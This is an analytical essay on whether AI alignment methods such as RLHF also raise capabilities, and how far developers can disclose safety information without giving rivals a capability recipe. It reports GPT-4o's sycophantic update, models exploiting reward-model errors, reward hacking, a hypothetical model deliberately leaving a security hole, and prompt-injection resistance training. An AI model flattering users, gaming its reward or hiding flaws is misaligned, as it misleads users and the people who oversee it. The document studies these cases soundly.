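# Alignment Techniques That Also Advance Capabilities, and the Limits of Safety-Only Disclosure

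## Alignment training and what a safety report can reveal

Alignment methods are training and supervision techniques that AI developers use to make a model act as they or its users intend. Several of the best-known methods, such as learning from human feedback and training on written principles, have also raised models' capability, meaning what a model is able to do. Reporting rules increasingly call for developers to describe how they keep their models safe, while letting them withhold trade secrets. These rules are based on the assumption that a developer can write a safety-only disclosure, a report that includes safety information (what a reader needs to judge how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work) but no capability recipe (the details that let another developer reproduce a gain in capability).

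OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) partly explains why the model follows its safety rules. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach its models to reason at length before they answer. During this training, the models learn to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. They can also reason through OpenAI's policies, which OpenAI says makes their answers more helpful and the models better at resisting attempts to get around the rules.

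Trying several strategies and catching mistakes also help a model solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, so OpenAI's explanation of a safeguard also partly explains why the model is capable. The passage is short, and nobody could rebuild Astra from it. But a regulator seeking more detail would ask which problems the model practised on and how OpenAI graded its attempts, and a rival would want the same information.

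### How developers train a model

Training has two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and picks up grammar, facts and considerable skill in the process. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training is all the training that follows.

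OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training process. OpenAI first trains the base model on examples of ideal responses from people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and OpenAI scores them with one or more reward signals, then adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

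A computer can check a sum or run a program, but most requests have no such test, and people are too slow to rate every response a model writes in training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to score the responses. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained a reward model on pairs of responses to give the better one the higher score. The scores can be used to train another model or to filter its answers afterwards. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on people's choices between answers is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Askell and colleagues expected the results of reinforcement learning to improve roughly in step with the reward model, since more accurate scores make better training signals.

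This training process serves other goals as well as safety. According to OpenAI, its reward signals take into account whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules of behaviour, and popular with users. Training adjusts the model on all of these together, so a better reward model, or a better way of combining signals, can improve both a model's behaviour and its mathematics in the same run.

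### The alignment tax

If safety training always made a model worse at its work, a description of the training would be of little use to a rival in search of capability. Researchers call such a loss the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) has a simple formula for it:

alignment tax = general score before safety training − general score after it

If alignment training lowers a model's capability score from 70 to 67, the alignment tax is 3. If the score instead rises to 73, the tax is −3, and the safety method has also improved capabilities. Many writers use the term more loosely. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, also counts extra developer time and computing. Those affect a company's budget, but the relevant fact for disclosure is whether the score rises or falls.

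Alignment methods can raise or lower a model's performance. Askell and colleagues gave their models a long prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, then tested them on two sets of Python programming problems. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse, but the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did noticeably better. On a different language test, the prompt slightly reduced performance at every size. A prompt is about the mildest alignment method, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive ones might still reduce performance.

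Some alignment training reduces capabilities. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier findings that base models beat their aligned versions on reasoning tests, that aligned models are worse at judging how certain they should be, and that RLHF makes answers less varied. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) has newer figures, which compare models item by item before and after post-training. All six model families lost more items than they gained, from 1.4 losses per gain in Qwen 3.5 to 5 in Gemma 4. However, the test measures only linguistic ability across many languages, and the comparison covers all of post-training, including any work to improve reasoning or coding, so the results are little evidence of what safety work does alone. They do show that a net score combines gains and losses, so the same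 method may lower scores on one test and raise them on another.

A dual-use method improves both safety and capability. Researchers in this field also use the term for a separate subject, the misuse of alignment methods. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that governments and companies can misuse these methods for censorship and manipulation.

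There is a reasonable case that safety and capability are different in kind, but working definitions of alignment combine them. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, separates intent alignment, which is whether a system is trying to do what people want, from competence, which is how well it does so. On that view, a developer could explain how it got a model to try without explaining how it got the model to succeed. Askell and colleagues, however, call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, where helpfulness includes doing the task efficiently and honesty includes giving accurate information. They wrote about two hundred test comparisons on these qualities without trying to separate alignment from capability, and found that larger models scored somewhat better even without an alignment prompt.

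### Results, targets and methods

Safety information comes in several forms, which differ in how much they reveal. Results describe how the model behaved in tests, targets describe the behaviour the developer wanted, and methods describe how the developer trained the model toward that behaviour.

Current system cards consist mostly of results. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, issued in September 2026, runs to more than two hundred pages, with nearly fifty on the alignment assessment alone. Only one substantive sentence covers post-training, and it states that the model went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" aimed at the values in Claude's constitution. The constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, is public, but the method for training the model to follow it is not. OpenAI's Astra card is similar, with about a page on data and training and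 more than twenty on the results of alignment tests.

Results are hard to interpret alone, though they look like the safest thing to publish because people cannot learn from a score how to achieve it. A model may do well on a test because it has become safer or because it was trained on similar questions, and only someone who knows what it was trained on can tell which. OpenAI dealt with this in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Without that detail about method, the high scores would mean much less. Six days after publication, the company also revised the card's alignment section to clarify, among other things, which tests it had built after training.

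Developers can also publish their targets with little downside, though a target can sometimes be part of the method. Some developers train a model by having an AI judge its answers against a written list of principles, so the list both states their aims and forms part of the training. Having a target also doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* pointed out that OpenAI's published rules of behaviour already included the explicit instruction "don't be sycophantic".

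The test results had not revealed the problem either. By OpenAI's account, its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody was testing specifically for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI attributed the problem to changes in its training method. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

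An outsider who saw only the targets and the results would probably have approved the update. A good test for flattery was missing, and it would have caught the problem without any outsider learning how the training worked. That is a reason to ask for better results before asking for methods. But people have to think of a test before they can run it, and a reviewer who knew that OpenAI had begun to reward its model for pleasing users would have had an obvious one to suggest. This evidence is tentative, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment.

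### The idea and the means to reproduce it

The sycophancy account also shows how much a developer can say about a method without revealing enough to reproduce it. OpenAI disclosed that it used user ratings as one reward signal among several, but not the relative weights of the signals, the number of ratings, how it cleaned them or the settings of the training run. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, criticized OpenAI for not even disclosing whether it had used other techniques as well. Readers could still make sense of the failure from what OpenAI did disclose. A competitor would have gained little from the same information, because the value of such a signal lies in the ratings, which come from having a great many users.

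A capability recipe has two parts. The first is the idea, which often fits in a sentence. The second is the data, settings, and know-how from failed attempts that a team needs to make the idea work. Safety readers can often make good use of the idea alone, but reproducing the result usually requires both parts.

OpenAI's work on prompt injection shows the same division in a current model. Prompt injections are malicious instructions, some hidden in web pages or other material a model reads, meant to divert it from the user's task. OpenAI discloses that it trains Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and that the model's success rate against hidden, or indirect, attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The card therefore gives the idea and the result, but not the attacks used in training, their number, or how OpenAI kept the model from becoming suspicious of legitimate instructions,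 which is presumably the difficult part.

The division is a matter of degree. A rival can still learn from a bare idea which direction is worth funding, and if the method is simple, the idea may be most of what the rival needs to reproduce it. A sentence about adding a new kind of feedback can greatly help a team that already has the data but had not thought of using it.

### Who reads a disclosure

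Different readers want different things from safety disclosures. Members of the public, including journalists and customers, mostly want to know whether a model is safe to use and whether the company keeps its word. Some documents for these readers are required by law, such as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act. Governments need enough information to enforce their rules, and some also test models themselves. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, contributed evaluations to the Astra card.

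A developer can show auditors and other outside reviewers more than it publishes, because it chooses the reviewers and can bind them to secrecy. Anthropic redacted some passages from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). It showed all of the removed text to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

Rival developers can read only the public version of a safety report, but they are the readers best equipped to use it. This gives developers a commercial reason to worry about what they publish, and sometimes a safety reason too. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It gave the public version of that model, Claude Fable 5, filters that block help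 with building frontier language models. The same concern would justify withholding a training method that works well, as would the wish to stay ahead. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave two grounds for redaction, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. Readers who have only the public text cannot check whether either ground justified a particular redaction.

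## Four views on separating safety information from capability recipes

Writers on AI safety disagree about how far a developer can separate safety information from a capability recipe. Some think whole areas of safety work have little to do with capability, so a report could cover only those areas. Others think making a model safe and making it capable are largely the same work. AE Studio, a technology company with an alignment research team, accepts the overlap and wants more of it. Several governance researchers would sort information by how detailed it is and who will read it, regardless of subject. Only the governance researchers were writing mainly about disclosure. The others were mostly arguing about which research people should do or publish, and their arguments do not always apply to disclosure.

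### Separating by subject

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that researchers can make AI safer without making it generally more capable, and that they should usually try to. They start from an old distinction between moral and intellectual virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind, and extra intelligence can make a model more careful or more destructive. A method that improves a safety score and also makes the model smarter therefore has an uncertain effect on overall risk. They call a gain in general capability that is a side effect of safety work a capabilities externality.

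Their main example is anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs or behaviour so that operators can respond. Ordinary image classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet, a standard image test, also tend to detect anomalies better. A researcher could therefore improve detection simply by building a more accurate classifier, but it would be no safer than ordinary progress would have made it. Some methods, however, improve detection beyond what a model's accuracy predicts while barely changing the accuracy. A developer could describe such a method in full and give a rival almost no help in building a more accurate model.

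Some goals that seem to mix safety and capabilities can also be separated into parts. Truthfulness, for instance, combines accuracy, calibration (expressing the right degree of confidence) and honesty. Hendrycks and Mazeika count accuracy as a capability and advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They are warier of training on users' preferences across general tasks such as summarising and writing code, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest instead modelling more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, which would have smaller side effects.

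Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) applied the same approach to the field, area by area, in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*. They chose problems that researchers could study without large capabilities externalities and discussed how progress on each might affect general capability. A regulator could use such a list to decide which subjects a public report should cover in full.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) reached a partly similar result. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, they asked which safety research rival states could share without advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information or giving each other openings for sabotage. They judged verification (ways to confirm claims about an AI system) and shared protocols (such as common rules for reporting incidents) less risky than the other areas they examined. A method for proving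 how much computing a training run used probably does nothing to improve the model, and protocols mostly record what all the parties already know.

So there is a fair amount that a developer could report freely, including its monitoring, its incident procedures and its methods for confirming its own claims. The trouble is what such a report would leave out. Hendrycks and Mazeika express the risk from a hazard as follows:

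risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the three factors interact. Here, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness (the ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations) reduces vulnerability. Alignment reduces the hazard itself, for example by making a model less inclined to deceive people or seek power. A report that omitted training would cover exposure and vulnerability reasonably well but include little about why the model itself is less hazardous than it might be. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to the model's reward signals, which a report confined to monitoring and protocols would have left out.

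Hendrycks and Mazeika were also advising researchers, who can study anomaly detection instead of human feedback if they are worried about side effects. But a regulator has to ask about the methods a developer actually used, including RLHF, which Hendrycks and Mazeika cite as a safety approach with predictable capability gains.

Showing that a safety method has no capability side effect would remove one reason to withhold it, but its developer may still have a commercial reason. Hendrycks and Mazeika define general capability by accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks, but companies compete on more than that. A method that makes a model reliably refuse to leak customers' data may win contracts without improving the model's mathematics, and its developer could reasonably call it a trade secret.

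### Safety and capability as the same work

The opposite view can be argued from a definition. Suppose that a system is aligned to the extent that it does what its user intends. The user of a chess program intends it to win, so every improvement in its play is also an improvement in alignment. Askell and colleagues' definition leads in this direction, since it counts efficient help as part of being aligned. Anthropic researchers came closer still in a 2022 paper on RLHF, in a passage that *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) quotes with approval: "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". If that is right, the alignment method can't be explained without the capability recipe.

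The argument depends on treating two kinds of failure as one. Suppose a user asks two models for a secure login page, and both pages have a security hole. The first model did its best but didn't know how to close the hole, while the second knew how and left it open on purpose. The two models are equally misaligned if we judge them by whether the user got what they intended. Christiano instead distinguishes what a system is trying to do from how well it does it, which makes the first model aligned but weak and the second capable but misaligned. More skill would fix the first model's page, but it would help the second model hide the hole better.

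So the definitional argument fails once willingness is distinguished from ability. One common use of the word "aligned" covers both, but that doesn't mean a developer must improve them together. Faster chips and better optimisation algorithms, for example, make models more capable without any alignment method, and nobody needs to read about either to judge whether a model is honest.

Willingness and ability are much harder to separate in training than in theory. A reward model gives a bad answer a low score whether the model that wrote it was unable or unwilling to do better, so training on those scores changes both. Capability tests have the same problem. A base model may have the knowledge to solve a problem but fail the test because it continues the text in some other direction. Training it to follow requests will raise its score, even if it learns nothing new about the subject. Strictly,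 that is a gain in willingness, but a rival without the method would still want it because customers pay for what a model does.

A better argument for inseparability concerns supervision and does not depend on the definition. As models take on work that people cannot easily check, developers look for ways to judge that work, such as training other models to find its faults. Researchers call this scalable oversight. Its safety purpose is to catch a strong model that is wrong or deceptive. But anyone who can tell good answers from bad ones on very hard problems can also use those judgments to train a model to solve them, so an oversight method becomes more useful for capabilities as it improves.

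*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) is an essay on why leading AI companies keep some safety research to themselves. In a LessWrong debate about it, one commenter thought scalable oversight made up a large share of the companies' safety research and was "quite useful for capabilities", so the companies probably would not want to publish it by default. The essay's author agreed that such work was hard to handle and was unsure whether anyone could separate the safety-relevant parts from the rest.

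AI companies seem to publish less than they used to. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* dates the change to around 2022, when companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to commercialise their products and restricted what staff could publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a *Financial Times* report of April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. It also quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said, however, that the company published most of its work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe). Steven Adler, who used to work there, reported pushback on several such projects. An Anthropic researcher said that colleagues were generally free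 to publish and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

These accounts are weak evidence that safety and capability are inseparable, because companies have many other reasons to keep research private. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company may want a reputation as the only safe developer, or an early lead in complying with future laws. It may also want to avoid questions about why it isn't using a safety method it found but considers too expensive. Publishing a problem without a solution also looks bad. The paper suggests that duller reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most of the unpublished work. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the *Financial Times* that the company had become cautious about papers that might make its Gemini models look bad, a concern unrelated to capability recipes, as well as papers that might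 help competitors.

The essay's comparison with self-driving cars better supports the inseparability view. In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry about why companies rarely share crash data. Some interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one called data "the new gold". Participants also said that how a company collects, stores and labels its data can reveal important features of its machine-learning models. Although crash data is clearly a safety subject, disclosing it in full would have revealed part of the design. However, the interviewees were describing raw data, and a summary of the same crashes would presumably reveal less.

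### Welcoming the overlap

AE Studio draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same facts. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that dual-use methods are the ones most worth finding, because companies will adopt them without being forced to. AE Studio also surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing alignment and advancing capabilities were mutually exclusive goals. The respondents also expected the group to be more hostile to capability work than it was. The survey cannot show whether these researchers' views are correct.

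AE Studio's argument about incentives assumes that companies will keep building more capable AI because trillions of dollars are at stake. Companies will adopt a safety method that makes a model worse only out of goodwill or because the law requires it. A method with no alignment tax gives them no reason to skip it, and one with a negative tax, which improves the model, gives even an indifferent company a reason to use it. AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which all the major developers adopted because, in its view, they could not compete otherwise. In the best case it can imagine, researchers would find a method that eliminated the existential risk from AI and improved capability so much that no developer could do without it.

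*Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025) develops the point with an analogy to solar power. The cost of solar panels fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and many buyers now choose them for their price rather than for the climate. AE Studio expects research spending could do the same for alignment. It proposes that governments offer grants, computing credits or preference in contracts to companies that adopt the best alignment methods or publish evidence of testing new ones. Rosenblatt (2025) published a version of the essay on AE Studio's site as *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. AE Studio now presents alignment to officials in Washington as a national asset.

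The ten recent results that the essay lists as evidence vary a good deal. Aligner, a small add-on model that corrects another model's answers to make them more helpful, honest and harmless, is a fair example of a dual-use method. Another result comes from training a model to criticise wrong solutions instead of copying right ones, which improved its mathematics with only about 50,000 examples. In a third, a model generates, recombines and refines its own answers to planning problems. The essay reports gains in skill but no measure of safety for these last two, so a sceptic could call them ordinary capability research. A fourth result averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF to get the best balance between alignment and the model's earlier skills. This is a way to reduce an alignment tax, which suggests that RLHF had weakened some of those skills.

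A reader of the essay warned that if governments subsidise alignment work, companies can present capability work as alignment work, and asked whether officials could tell the difference. Disclosure has the reverse problem, because a company that wants to withhold a safety method can relabel it as a capability method.

AE Studio also wants results shared, and says that the field gains when more organisations contribute. But the incentives in its argument discourage sharing. A company adopts a method with a negative alignment tax because the method gives it an advantage, and it keeps that advantage longer by keeping the method secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the example of a technique that reliably reduces reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. The technique would make a model safer and more useful, so its developer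 might not want competitors to have it. If companies are least willing to publish the best dual-use methods, those methods may spread slowly unless someone requires or pays for disclosure.

The main objection to this approach is that faster progress in capability could cancel the gain in safety. Suppose a method makes models half as dangerous at every level of capability, but also makes each level arrive a year sooner. Whether the world is better off depends on how people would have used that year. The trade may be a bad one if they would have developed much better safety methods, but it is close to a pure gain if they would have wasted the time.

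AE Studio's defence is that companies are advancing quickly anyway, so a safety method adds little to their speed. In the discussion of the clean-energy essay, a defender argued that with capabilities accelerating, it was better for alignment to advance too. A critic replied that this would be right if the arrival date of very powerful AI were fixed, but that research changes the date. Both sides have a point, and they disagree mostly about how much safety methods speed up AI progress. People who worked on RLHF, the obvious test case, still argue over how much it did so.

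Another reply, in the discussion of the first essay, is harder for AE Studio to answer. The commenter distinguished the average effect of alignment work on the usefulness of AI from the relative difficulty of building safe and dangerous AI. Even if alignment work made today's models more useful across the board, which would be a real negative tax, a dangerous version of some far more powerful future system could still be easier to build than a safe one. AE Studio accepted the distinction and answered that its hopes rested on methods that would also steer developers away from the dangerous version. The first essay acknowledges that robust methods of this sort do not yet exist.

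### Separating by detail and reader

A fourth group of writers would separate the information about a method into parts, rather than have developers disclose or withhold all of it, as the earlier views do. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers send different information to different recipients. Only government would receive information about how a developer builds a model, including its training techniques. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports. For instance, a report on a safety incident would describe the dangerous use of the model but not its training methods or data.

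Kolt and colleagues start by dividing information by subject. Their government-only category includes human feedback and training objectives such as reward functions, while their category for wider sharing includes a "detailed explanation of alignment techniques". For a model trained with RLHF, the human feedback and the reward function are the alignment technique, so the same facts belong in both categories. They acknowledge that state-of-the-art alignment techniques are both a capability and a way to reduce risk, and that it is unclear who should receive information about them, but they do not offer a precise rule.

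The natural solution is to share different levels of detail with different audiences. Other developers might learn that a company rewards its model for admitting uncertainty and how much this reduced false statements. The government might also receive the reward function and a sample of the data. Bucknall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to cooperation between states. They note that a shared protocol's sensitivity can depend on how specific it is, and that states will find it easier to agree on protocols that describe outcomes instead of actions. For example, a standard for protecting model weights could state general requirements while each developer kept its own security measures secret.

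They also give the example of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries benefited if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The comparison is limited because a lock on a bomb does not make the bomb more powerful, whereas RLHF adjusts the model itself and can also make it more capable. The example therefore supports sharing basic designs of safety devices more than sharing basic descriptions of training.

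In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to models that companies use internally, especially to automate AI research, before or without releasing them. They sort information about these models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For each category, they weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks and look for ways to reduce the risks. They intend the results for public documents such as system cards and for the private reports that new laws in California, New York and the European Union call for. They treat safety mitigations the same way as capabilities, which seems right, because information about a safeguard isn't necessarily suitable for every reader.

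Dividing information by level of detail can fail in two ways. If a method is simple, even the bare idea can reveal too much, and if it is complicated, a summary vague enough to be safe may be too vague to check. Kolt and colleagues themselves say that meaningful insight into a model trained with RLHF requires granular information about the feedback, the reward model and the policy (the model under training). Someone outside the company then has to receive that information, and the choice of recipient matters a great deal.

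Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to be able to protect secrets, understand what they receive, act on it and remain independent. They doubt that governments can do all of this yet. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggested that a trusted intermediary might help decide which details are safe to share, and pointed to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. From what was public, the agreement did not appear to cover alignment techniques. When a commenter asked how many full-time staff the Forum had and whom they answered to, the essay's author conceded having recommended it too quickly.

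Even so, this view has an advantage over the others. It is compatible with thinking that some safety work adds almost nothing to capabilities, that scalable oversight adds more, and that some dual-use methods should spread, and it can still be used to guide what a developer writes in each case. Its weakness is that it leaves the hard decisions to whoever draws the lines.

### Questions that divide the views

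Much of the disagreement is about whether the same part of a technique improves both safety and capability. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and usually reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. A commenter on AE Studio's first essay expected that if a developer told these people to ignore harmlessness, the model would lose no capability and might gain some. If so, the harmlessness judgments are separable, and a developer could describe them in detail while keeping the rest private. AE Studio replied that RLHF improves alignment and capability by its nature, and pointed to the large difference between GPT-4 and its base model. Both could be right, because RLHF teaches several things at once. Developers could test how separable the gains are by training the same model with and without each kind of judgment.

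The case for separating information by subject assumes that someone can reliably measure the overlap between safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend testing every safety method on both its safety goal and general capability. But the results may not be stable, since they can depend on the choice of tests, and a higher score may reflect a model's willingness to do the task more than new skill. That difference could matter to a regulator estimating how dangerous the model might become in other hands.

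People also disagree about how much a description helps rivals. Companies behave as though it helps a lot, but a former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The essay suggests that this might help laboratories near one another but would probably not reach those in China. If nearby competitors hear the main ideas anyway, redaction mostly keeps those ideas from regulators, outside researchers and more distant rivals. Whether redaction is worthwhile then depends on which of those readers the developer is worried about.

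The views also differ on how much detail a reader needs, which depends more on the reader's task than on who the reader is. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish finding out what data a model was trained on from confirming a developer's claim to have used a particular dataset. An investigator trying to find out what the data was may have to see almost everything. A developer might one day be able to prove a specific claim about the data without revealing anything else, but the methods for doing so are still immature.

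## Human feedback and reward models

RLHF is a good test of these views because developers once described it in unusual detail. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a long paper on the method that included formulas, amounts of data and failures. From these papers and later work, readers can largely tell which parts of RLHF make a model more useful, which make it safer, and whether a developer could describe the safety parts alone.

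### Turning choices into scores

RLHF starts from people's choices between answers. A developer could instead have people write good answers for the model to copy, but a comparison also shows the model what to avoid. Askell and colleagues found that learning from comparisons worked much better than copying when answers varied in quality by degree, as summaries do. When answers were either right or wrong, as with a program that passes or fails its tests, comparisons gave little benefit over copying.

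*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a base model, into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them prompts that came mostly from its customers. The contractors wrote good answers to some of these prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked four to nine model-generated answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

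OpenAI then trained a reward model on the pairs. The training minimised an error measure called the loss, which for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, log is the natural logarithm, and σ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability, with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first answer is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the person had chosen the other answer, the predicted probability of that choice would have been only 0.18. The loss would have been about 1.70, and training would have changed the scores much more.

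The formula has no term for safety or any other quality. The scores reflect whatever the contractors preferred, and OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### Training against the scores

In the final step, an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model) trains the model against the reward model's scores. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts here and needed no further human judgements. But a reward model only imitates human judgement, and a model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that it overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point:

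objective = average of [r(answer) − β × log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))]

In this formula, p is the probability that the model now gives the answer, p₀ is the same probability before this step, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer twenty times as likely, the penalty is about 0.3, so an answer that scores 2.0 would count as 1.7.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version, in which the penalty was so weak that the researchers thought it might be unnecessary. With β set at 0.001 and the average of the logarithm usually below 100, the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the score. By the formula for σ, a gap of 0.1 raises the chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer from 50% to only about 52.5%.

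Anthropic also measured how far it could trust the reward model. It split its comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against one and scored that model's answers with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the language model was exploiting the reward model's errors. Larger reward models were more robust. Anthropic also spent about five weeks collecting new comparisons from its latest models, which it retrained roughly once a week. In a controlled test with the same amount of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred a model trained partly on these newer comparisons.

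A rival could copy both formulas quickly, but comparisons from a series of improving models are much harder to reproduce because they require the models, the crowdworkers and several rounds of training.

### InstructGPT's gains and losses

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text.

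The small model probably had no more knowledge than the large one. GPT-3 often failed because it continued a prompt instead of following the instruction in it. In one example, which OpenAI chose as an illustration, the prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote more story prompts, while InstructGPT began the story. Much of the gain was therefore in willingness rather than ability, as defined earlier.

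Customers valued the gain anyway, and it took little computation. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, additional money was better spent on alignment than on larger models. That conclusion would have been useful to a competitor in 2022 even without OpenAI's data.

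RLHF also had an alignment tax. On public tests, the model fell below GPT-3 at reading comprehension, translation from French to English, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday descriptions. A stronger drift penalty did not solve the problem. It reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores. OpenAI had more success when it added another term to the objective:

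γ × average of log p(pretraining text)

The pretraining term in InstructGPT's objective rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight. Adding the term reduced the drops in performance on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and the contractors liked the answers just as much. The model still trailed GPT-3 at reading comprehension and translation. The term was there to preserve capability, so readers didn't need to know about it to judge whether InstructGPT was safe.

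InstructGPT was only somewhat safer than GPT-3. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in training, but had contractors prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction. When prompted to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because RLHF had taught it to follow instructions, including bad ones.

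### Anthropic's separate data

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and about 44,000 for harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked models for help with written tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful answers, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of the two, which the reward model learned to score lower.

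Anthropic then trained models of seven sizes on the combined data. The small models showed a severe alignment tax, but the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models did better than their base versions on every test of knowledge, common sense and story completion except a trivia test. Most of the comparisons in the data came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may simply have suited large models better.

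RLHF also made larger models better at programming. Bai and colleagues applied the same training to models already trained on Python code, using comparisons that contained hardly any code. Again the smaller models got worse and the larger ones solved more problems. Bai and colleagues presumed the larger models had become better at following instructions in general. The gains were modest, though, and putting a couple of code examples in a base model's prompt raised its score slightly more than RLHF did, so a rival could have had this gain without RLHF.

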